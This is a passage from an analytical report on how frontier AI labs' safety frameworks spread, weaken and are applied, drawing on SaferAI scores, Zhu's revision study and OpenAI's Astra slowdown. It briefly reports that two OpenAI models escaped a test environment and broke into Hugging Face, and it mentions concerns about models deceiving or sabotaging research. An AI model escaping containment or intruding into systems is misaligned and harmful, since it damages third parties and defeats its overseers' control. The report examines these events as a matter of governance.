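The documents differ most where the companies' leaders disagree. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether Claude has interests that matter morally, and hopes Claude will hold good values as its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports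 that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

Anthropic also wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values. Microsoft may have learned from that, or from OpenAI's ranking of instructions. But it published its draft during a month of public alarm about AI agents that had broken into websites. After such incidents, a company could easily think of telling its models to accept shutdown without reading a rival's text. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so any borrowing had so far affected only the document.

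OpenAI and Anthropic have both waived copyright in the current versions of their documents, so a rival could legally copy the text word for word. Microsoft instead wrote its own document, with a different name and emphasis.

### Does cost explain what labs don't copy?

Despite this evidence, the labs may still be imitating each other, because control rights are much harder to copy than public documents. A company can copy a public document in weeks, with little more than its chief executive's approval. When Anthropic created the trust's stock, it also gave its newer investors a seat on the board, and its founders gave up the power to choose most of the directors. A rival could want a similar trust and still be unable to persuade its shareholders. Imitation can also be slow. Golden parachutes spread slowly in the 1980s, yet Davis and Greve found that companies were following their neighbours.

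This reply fits almost any outcome, because we can credit imitation when a structure spreads and call the structure too burdensome to copy when it doesn't. To test the reply, we need structures that labs could have copied easily.

New companies provide one test of imitation, because they have few investors to persuade. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines both started after Anthropic had publicly described its trust, and neither adopted one. But a trust would have reduced their founders' control, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati were both at OpenAI when its nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

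Appointing a risk officer is easier, since any large company can give one executive responsibility for risk without changing its share structure. Anthropic has described such a post in detail since 2023. Yet in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median company scores 0% on having one, and seven of the twelve score 0% on involving internal auditors. OpenAI's promise to stop competing was even easier to copy, at least on paper, because it was only a sentence or two long and had been public since 2018. No other major lab is known to have made the same promise.

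Labs probably hesitate to copy a rule because of what it might later stop executives from doing, not because of the expense of writing it or paying someone to run it. If so, labs should readily copy vocabulary and testing methods but rarely copy limits on their own leaders, which is roughly what happened with the first three safety frameworks.

The separate-origins explanation also has a problem, because founders' aims don't predict governance structures very well. Safe Superintelligence's stated commitment to safety is at least as strong as Anthropic's, yet its founders chose an ordinary corporation. Their choice may have depended less on their aims than on whom they trusted to pursue them.

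Anthropic's listing has made a trust easier to defend to investors, because a founder who wants one can now point to the company's record share sale. But the founder would still have to let other people choose most of the board, which Anthropic's founders accepted only with an override in place.

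## Does practice spread along with the paper?

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks that share a method and much of their vocabulary. If they published them mainly to look legitimate, the documents should become more similar while the companies' conduct stays as different as before. If the method itself spread, companies with similar frameworks should also test their models and withhold them from release in similar ways, even when this costs them money.

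Earlier research on AI ethics gives some reason to expect that labs' documents will converge but their practices won't. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, cites work that found surprisingly wide agreement on principles such as fairness, safety and privacy. Organisations often failed to turn these principles into daily practice, partly because the staff responsible had unclear mandates and performance targets that left out ethics. But safety frameworks are more specific than lists of principles, so people should be more likely to notice if a company ignores its own.

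### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of the documents. Researchers at SaferAI based 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored all twelve frameworks on each. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for one it covers in sparse detail and 100% for an exemplary treatment. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

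Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI is second with 33%, and Google DeepMind has 20%. The low scores are unsurprising because the researchers took their standard from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades.

Six companies had all nine common elements of a safety framework in METR's December 2025 table, but their scores on SaferAI's criteria range from 18% (Microsoft) to 34% (Anthropic). The companies therefore agree more on which subjects a framework should cover than on what to promise about them.

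### How much a lab could gain by copying

SaferAI's hypothetical company, which combines the best existing version of every item, shows how much a real company could gain by copying. Suppose there were only two items, testing and auditing, with equal weight. One company scores 90% on testing and 10% on auditing, and another scores the reverse. Both average 50%, but either could reach 90% by copying what the other does on the item where it scores 10% itself.

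A company that adopted the best existing version of each item would score 54% across all 65 criteria, three times the median. Even Anthropic would gain 20 percentage points. If labs copied each other thoroughly, companies' current scores would be almost as high as this combined score, because every company would already have done this.

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same overall score, but they have adopted quite different governance arrangements.

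| Governance item | Best score | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 75% | 0% |
| Committee of managers for AI risk | 90% (G42) | 0% | 0% |
| Advisory group that reviews test results | 90% (OpenAI) | 10% | 90% |
| Board committee for risk | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | 25% | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% (Anthropic) | 75% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 25% | 0% |
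| Outside audit | 90% (G42) | 75% | 50% |

Either company could adopt several of the other's arrangements without new research or its investors' consent. Anthropic has since added a safety and risk committee to its board, which narrows one of these gaps. G42's high scores call for some caution because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

Part of the overall gap comes from the method. The researchers took the highest of twelve scores on every item, so each generous reading of a vague passage may have raised that maximum. That can't explain a difference between 0% and 90%. Labs may also think some of the items are useless. For example, OpenAI might see no need for a risk officer when it already has an advisory group. The gap is good evidence against thorough copying, but labs could still be copying a structure and a few definitions and leaving out the rest.

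Large companies with long-established boards score surprisingly low on governance. Google DeepMind scores 12% and Meta 15%, both below the median of 20%, while Amazon and Microsoft are only slightly above it. These companies have years of experience with auditors and risk committees, so they wouldn't need to copy another lab. They may think frontier AI needs different arrangements, or they may have left their existing ones out of their frameworks. Microsoft scores highest on internal audit because it says its ordinary company audits cover its framework. Google and Amazon could have similar arrangements that they don't mention.

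### What companies did about their White House promises

SaferAI scored only what companies had written in their frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. It examines all sixteen companies that made the eight promises: the original seven in 2023, eight more that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

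They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple did worst, with 13%.

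Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on the promise to help people identify AI-generated audio and images. But half of the sixteen didn't make models that produce either, and many of those got full marks because the promise hardly applied to them. The eight that did averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven scored zero and none of the others met all three indicators.

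Decoupling predicts this pattern. All sixteen companies report what their models can do, which customers want to know anyway and outsiders can easily check. Hardly anyone outside a company can see how well it guards its weights. But describing those defences publicly could help thieves, so some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the scores on sharing information. All sixteen companies had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group run by a government agency, so they got the point for joining a forum. Only seven got the point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum. Joining a group is easier to copy and announce than telling competitors about a dangerous model.

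The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the companies that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better.

### When OpenAI slowed work on Astra

Scores can't show what a lab does when its own rules become burdensome. OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026. It had promised in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that a model at the "Critical" level of danger would need safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. For cyberattacks, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds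 of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

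Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some of the training for its latest models and said its largest planned run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

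Besides taking time, these measures had a financial cost for OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, even though, according to Fortune (2026), it regards sales for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue.

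The framework was only one reason for the slowdown. In July, two other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI linked the two-week pause to that incident. It would probably have tightened its security even without a framework. But Astra had no part in the breach, and OpenAI cited the framework's threshold when it paused some of the work on that model. A policy that existed only for show would not have given OpenAI a reason to do that.

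OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough, 25 days after it first raised the alarm. On a strict reading, its framework required it to halt development completely until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new rules. It announced many of those rules on the same day, so it could argue that it had already met the condition for continuing.

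### Promises that labs missed, or may have missed

xAI provides the clearest example of a lab that didn't apply its own limit. In August 2025, it published a framework that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, whose account draws on tracking by a watchdog called the Midas Project, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. She points out that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts as a coding agent.

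A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, one point inside the limit. The limit may have affected how xAI trained it, but a result that close could also be luck.

xAI had missed another promise the month before. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. At the time, that framework was only a draft.

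OpenAI's case from February 2026 is more disputed. After it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity, the Midas Project accused the company of skipping the safeguards that its framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

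Only a month earlier, SB 53 had made it illegal for OpenAI to break its own framework. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Without a ruling, nobody can be sure whether OpenAI broke the framework, but it was convenient for the company to decide what the rule meant as it released the model.

The same problem came up after the Hugging Face breach. Several experts thought the models involved had already reached the Critical level, weeks before OpenAI warned about Astra. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026), Nolan reports that OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the Critical level, but noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI later said that it had rated one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

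A lab can avoid a burdensome rule without openly breaking it by deciding that a model hasn't reached the threshold that triggers it. Karnofsky has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that conclusion under Anthropic's earlier policy, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions. A lab can also rewrite its policy, and Zhu found that 75% of the changes traced in such policies weakened or removed a commitment.

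### Is internal practice better than the documents suggest?

Companies could reply that all these studies underestimate them. A detailed public promise can create legal liability, so a cautious lawyer may prefer vague text even when the safety staff do careful work. Companies may also share information privately with governments. They never told the White House they would publish proof of what they had done, apart from one promise about public reporting.

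Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. On 12 February 2026, the new version scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new risk tests after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these tests, Google first pointed to its tests of the older model, then said it had also carried out additional safety evaluations. If so, Google had done more than its published documents showed, but outsiders had no way to check.

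A company's internal practice can also be worse than its documents suggest. SaferAI's researchers note that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious rules, since it is less likely to have to apply them. That may be true of G42, which comes second on governance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. Until there are, the possibility of better internal practice is a reason to distrust the exact scores, but not to assume that they are too low.

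### Do better frameworks go with better conduct?

If frameworks were purely ceremonial, a company's score for its document should be only weakly related to its score for keeping promises. Eight companies appear in both studies, so their two scores can be compared.

| Company | SaferAI's framework score | White House promises, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
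| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The rankings are very similar, which would be surprising if companies' practices were completely decoupled from their written policies. But both studies give companies higher scores for publishing a lot, so part of the match may reflect a willingness to write things down.

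The dates also suggest that the companies' conduct didn't result from their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere all published their first frameworks in February 2025, after the period covered by the White House study, so the frameworks can't have caused their scores. Companies that were already doing more, or at least disclosing more, probably went on to write more detailed frameworks.

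The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades also don't fit the idea that labs share documents but not practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, a C+ and a C for their frameworks, but all three got a C+ for risk assessment. Three coarse grades are limited evidence, but on this measure the labs' risk assessment was more alike than their frameworks. Across the wider industry, Cumming (2025) blamed poor safety practices mainly on the uneven depth, specificity and quality of implementation, which suggests that companies carry out their policies to different degrees rather than all ignoring them.

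Decoupling does predict how the companies treat inspection, which Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to keep ceremonial. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they had worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

It has more trouble explaining the Astra slowdown. DiMaggio and Powell would expect a safety team to gain some real influence, and OpenAI had a preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the team remains, it may have insisted on the slowdown. If it was disbanded, OpenAI applied the framework to Astra a month later, which would suggest that people elsewhere in the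 company had come to take the rules seriously.

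## Does one lab's retreat pull others along?

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, following a framework it had loosened the year before. Several rivals had loosened theirs too. Most prominently, Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026 to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards weren't ready.

If other labs had made similar pledges only because Anthropic had one, they now had less reason to keep them. They would also face less criticism for dropping their pledges, as Japanese companies did when they cut jobs after their rivals. But labs that paid no attention to Anthropic might also drop their pledges if pausing had become too expensive for every lab.

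### Exceptions for what competitors do

A lab that promises to pause has to decide what to do if its rivals carry on. Several labs have dealt with this through competitor clauses, which allow or require a lab to change its own rules depending on what rivals do. METR's 2023 proposal included such an exception.

| Date | Lab | When the lab could relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an "extreme emergency" |
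| October 2024 | Anthropic | If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | If its model added little to the risk from competitors' models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | At any time, for safeguards it now only recommends to the whole industry, unless it had a clear lead or its close competitors all had strong safeguards |

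Anthropic's first clause was very narrow. Williams and Freund quote its example of an emergency, in which "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. A year later, Anthropic could invoke its clause if an ordinary competitor had weaker safeguards, even without an emergency, although it said it would then press the American government to regulate.

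Anthropic softened the pledge itself in the same revision. From October 2024, Anthropic would no longer automatically pause if a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready. Instead, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two executives could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic did keep a narrower promise to pause training if, before level 3 security was in place, a model became as capable as one that required it.

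OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own, and announced the addition in its framework's change log. The clauses use similar logic, but OpenAI's applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's also applied to a rival that was about to cross a threshold.

Google DeepMind followed five months later with a revision of its Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the revision as covering more risks. Unlike the previous version, it also let the company consider competitors when deciding whether a model was safe to release. The reasoning is clearer in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, the company considers the extra risk from releasing its own "likely low". It can also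 judge its security adequate if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had competitor clauses before Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026, so the withdrawal can't have caused them. Anthropic's broader clause of October 2024 is a more plausible cause, because both labs had time to read it and each added a similar clause within a year.

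But all three labs were also getting closer to their own thresholds. A pledge to pause doesn't constrain a lab while its models are too weak to trigger it. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both came close to their thresholds for help with biological weapons. Lawyers or executives at each lab could have independently asked what would happen if only their company had to pause.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

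Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which every party would be better off if all of them acted, but any party that acts alone loses out. The danger to the public depends on what every frontier developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

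As Williams and Freund point out, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the finding would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its level 3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a government from stealing a model, appear only as recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it will grade itself against. Every three to six months, it promises to publish a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models and why it went ahead with them.

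Three promises still depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams or speed it up dramatically:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
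- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that case, which is also the one Anthropic used to justify the change. Williams and Freund describe the difference as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. For the most demanding safeguards, it now starts lower and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

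Five weeks later, Anthropic moved back towards the pledge. In text now in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it says that it may also pause in other situations and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification. A promise to consider pausing is much weaker than a promise to pause, but rivals will find it harder to cite Anthropic as a lab that rejected pauses altogether.

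Williams and Freund warned that other companies might use the new policy "as an excuse to weaken their commitments" without adding anything in return. They worried most about promises to pause. They still came to view the update more favourably than they had at first, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also hoped other companies would copy the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

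### How one departure could bring down five pledges

A simple threshold model shows how such a warning might come true. Suppose five labs each have a pause pledge, and each will drop it once a certain number of others have. Lab A drops its pledge for its own reasons. Lab B will follow after one departure, Lab C after two, Lab D after three and Lab E after four.

Lab A's departure is enough to make Lab B leave. Those two departures lead Lab C to leave, followed by Lab D and then Lab E. All five labs have now dropped their pledges, although Labs B through E would have kept theirs if Lab A had.

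Now suppose that Lab B is slightly more stubborn and needs two departures instead of one.

| Lab | Departures it needs to see | Outcome | Departures needed if Lab B is more stubborn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Leaves | 0 | Leaves |
| B | 1 | Leaves | 2 | Stays |
| C | 2 | Leaves | 2 | Stays |
| D | 3 | Leaves | 3 | Stays |
| E | 4 | Leaves | 4 | Stays |

After Lab A leaves, no other lab follows, because each needs to see at least two departures before it leaves too. The labs are almost exactly as willing to imitate each other as before, but four pledges survive instead of none. So if one lab drops its pledge and the others keep theirs, we can't conclude that the others ignore their rivals, since one more departure might cause the remaining pledges to collapse.

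Outside pressure can cause that departure. If Lab E also drops its pledge, perhaps to win a government contract, Labs B and C will have seen two departures and will drop theirs, and Lab D will follow them. A common cause that directly affected only two labs would then have led all five to drop their pledges.

The model also gives every departure equal weight. Briscoe and Safford's work on controversial practices suggests that a prominent supporter's change of mind may influence others more. If Anthropic is Lab A and its rivals give its decision twice the usual weight, Labs B and C both leave at once, even in the version where labs are more reluctant to leave, and the others follow.

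Real competitor clauses make some of these thresholds explicit. Under Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's 2025 clause, one rival was enough to let the lab relax its safeguards. But version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits it to matching its rivals' overall safety efforts, with a delay if necessary, only if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. One careless lab can therefore release the others from their promises, but a careful lab acting alone can at most get them to adopt its less demanding safeguards.

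These clauses, however, depend on what rivals do rather than what they publish. Anthropic didn't trigger OpenAI's clause by rewriting a policy, because the clause applies only if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The labs' own rules could therefore let one lab's weaker safeguards lead others to weaken theirs, but weaker policy documents would have to spread through imitation or embarrassment.

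### Zhu's study of framework revisions

To find out whether other labs followed Anthropic, we need a record of what each lab changed and when. Zhu built one by comparing successive versions of the frameworks. The study covers twelve revisions by seven labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

Zhu first listed every commitment in the older version, meaning any statement that bound the company to a practice, however weakly. Zhu then looked for the matching passage in the newer version and decided whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. The comparison produced 710 entries.

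A change counted as material only if it affected what the promise covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" counted, but moving a sentence to another section didn't.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it elsewhere. This share doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened overall, because the companies also added 173 commitments. If we count every addition as a strengthening, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but leaving out these mixed cases lowers the 75% figure only to 70%.

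Zhu then checked whether the company's announcement or change log disclosed each change. OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision. It clearly announced 18 of them, mentioned the general area of another 14 without saying what had changed or in which direction, and left out 10. It therefore failed to announce 57% of the changes, or 24% if mentioning the general area counts as announcing a change. Across the eight revisions that came with some explanation, these figures were 64% and 30%.

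Companies were less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, they didn't clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore usually gave some sign that a subject had changed, but were less likely to admit that a promise about it had become weaker. For example, OpenAI didn't mention in its change log that it had dropped its promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. Only a discretionary provision for outside evaluation remained.

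Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling. Rivals can easily overlook a quiet weakening, so they are less likely to imitate it. But Anthropic explained at length in February 2026 why it had given up its pause pledge, so a rival that wanted to do the same could copy its reasoning as well as its decision.

#### How far to trust the coding

Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did much of the coding, including the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Claude repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of Claude then coded those entries again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Only Zhu checked the results by hand.

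The two additional models closely matched Zhu's codes on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The count of weakenings is therefore more reliable than the finding about unannounced changes.

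The results don't suggest that the Claude model favoured Anthropic, its developer. Version 3.0 made 60 material changes to Anthropic's existing commitments, and 56 of them were weakenings. Among the larger revisions, only OpenAI's 2025 revision had a higher share, at 30 of 32.

### Other labs before and after February 2026

If Anthropic's retreat led other labs to retreat too, their later revisions should contain a higher proportion of weakenings than their earlier ones. Zhu's counts allow a rough comparison. The table excludes Anthropic, and it excludes Naver because only a summary of Naver's first framework is publicly available in English.

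| Lab | Date of revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | 30 December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total before February 2026 | | 66 | 22 | 30 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
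| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Total from February 2026 | | 50 | 37 | 86 |

The proportion of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 75% to 57%. Google DeepMind and Meta both strengthened more commitments than they weakened, less than two months after Anthropic's announcement. In a simple cascade, the proportion of weakenings would have risen as other labs followed Anthropic.

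Microsoft probably belongs in the earlier group. It gives only the month of its revision, and even if it published after Anthropic, it had at most four days to react. Without Microsoft, the later figures are 41 weakenings and 33 strengthenings, so 55% are weakenings. If we include both Microsoft's revision and Naver's July 2026 revision, the figures are 61 weakenings and 41 strengthenings, or 60%. Either way, the share of weakenings is lower than before.

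But the fall comes largely from which labs happened to revise their frameworks. OpenAI's very one-sided revision is in the earlier group, and by July 2026 OpenAI hadn't revised its Preparedness Framework again. Only Google DeepMind and xAI appear in both periods. Together they made 36 weakenings and 20 strengthenings before February 2026, and 30 weakenings and 20 strengthenings afterwards. Their combined share of weakenings hardly changed, from 64% to 60%, while Google DeepMind's own share fell by almost half and xAI's rose.

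The comparison is therefore better evidence against a large, general cascade than for any improvement. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because the later figures come from four documents, one of which was probably published too early to show one. Meta and Google DeepMind may also have settled most of their text before Anthropic published version 3.0, in which case their revisions are little evidence of how they reacted to it.

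New laws may also have hidden some imitation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes itself in its change log as an update after the EU Code and the laws in California and New York. Microsoft added two risks that the EU Code covers, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If governments were pushing labs to add commitments while Anthropic's example encouraged them to drop others, the total number of commitments could look much the same as if neither had any effect.

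The reviews that accompanied the April revisions were fairly positive. Meta called its new version "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and the version's 57 additions give this predictable claim some support. Meta promised detailed reports on the risks of new models and, where appropriate, reports to the relevant authorities on the risks of models it uses internally. Williams and Freund had feared that companies would weaken their promises without offering more transparency, but Meta at least offered more transparency. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's update, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, though its new governance section was thin.

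### Numerical rules that labs dropped

Several labs also replaced numbers in their frameworks with less exact language, a retreat that is easier to trace than general weakening. Some of those numbers may originally have been copied.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave up the sixfold safety buffer in its testing rules, saying that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the new one referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In June 2026, xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. It had already released a model that exceeded it, so it had a reason to drop the limit regardless of Anthropic's example.

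In June 2024, a month after Google DeepMind published its first framework, Naver said that it aimed to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Google DeepMind had used the same two intervals. The companies are unlikely to have chosen both numbers independently, so Naver probably took them from Google DeepMind or from a source both had used.

If Naver had copied the rule without a strong reason of its own, it should have been willing to drop the rule after Google DeepMind did. By April 2026, Google DeepMind was using meaningful new abilities or material gains in performance to decide whether to test new versions of a model. Naver abandoned its own schedule in July 2026 and said it would use separate criteria for context, use and impact. The order fits copying, but Naver didn't adopt Google DeepMind's replacement. Both companies may instead have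 found that a sixfold increase was hard to measure or no longer a useful guide to danger.

### Four labs and their pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report seems to contradict Zhu's later figures. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. They blamed Anthropic in particular, and one said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

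Both findings can be correct because Zhu and the institute measured different things. Zhu counts every commitment equally, so withdrawing a promise to pause and reviewing a policy less often each count as one weakening. A lab could strengthen ten minor commitments and weaken the only one that would seriously affect its business, which is the one the institute examined.

Meta's revision shows how this can happen. Meta's change log records that its measure for a model that reached the "high" risk level changed from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations" in 2026. This weakened the policy, but less than the two labels suggest. Meta had already planned to reduce the danger of such models, and it now requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack before it releases one to the public. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* also applies the company's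 thresholds to models that would "substantially contribute" to a threat, whereas the earlier test was whether they would "uniquely enable" one. The new test could cover more models, since a model can contribute to a threat that people could also carry out by other means.

The dates don't support the idea that Anthropic's February announcement led the other three labs to retreat from their pledges. OpenAI had added its competitor clause ten months earlier, and Google DeepMind five months earlier. Only Meta clearly made its main change afterwards, within six weeks. But Meta had begun narrowing its framework much earlier, in March 2025, when it replaced the published file without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

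A longer cascade that began with Anthropic's broader clause in October 2024 fits the dates better. OpenAI would have followed in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September. Anthropic would then have gone further in February 2026, when its rivals' clauses made doing so somewhat easier to defend. This is plausible, but none of the companies has described its decision that way. Anthropic justified version 3.0 by what careless competitors might do in future, not by what OpenAI or Google DeepMind had written.

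The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several members of its panel share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Those views may have affected how harshly the reviewers judged the changes. But the main facts are in the companies' own documents, and Williams and Freund, who judged version 3.0 much more favorably, agree that Anthropic dropped its pledge.

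Labs may still pause after weakening their written pledges. OpenAI slowed work on Astra even though it had its competitor clause at the time.

### Military use

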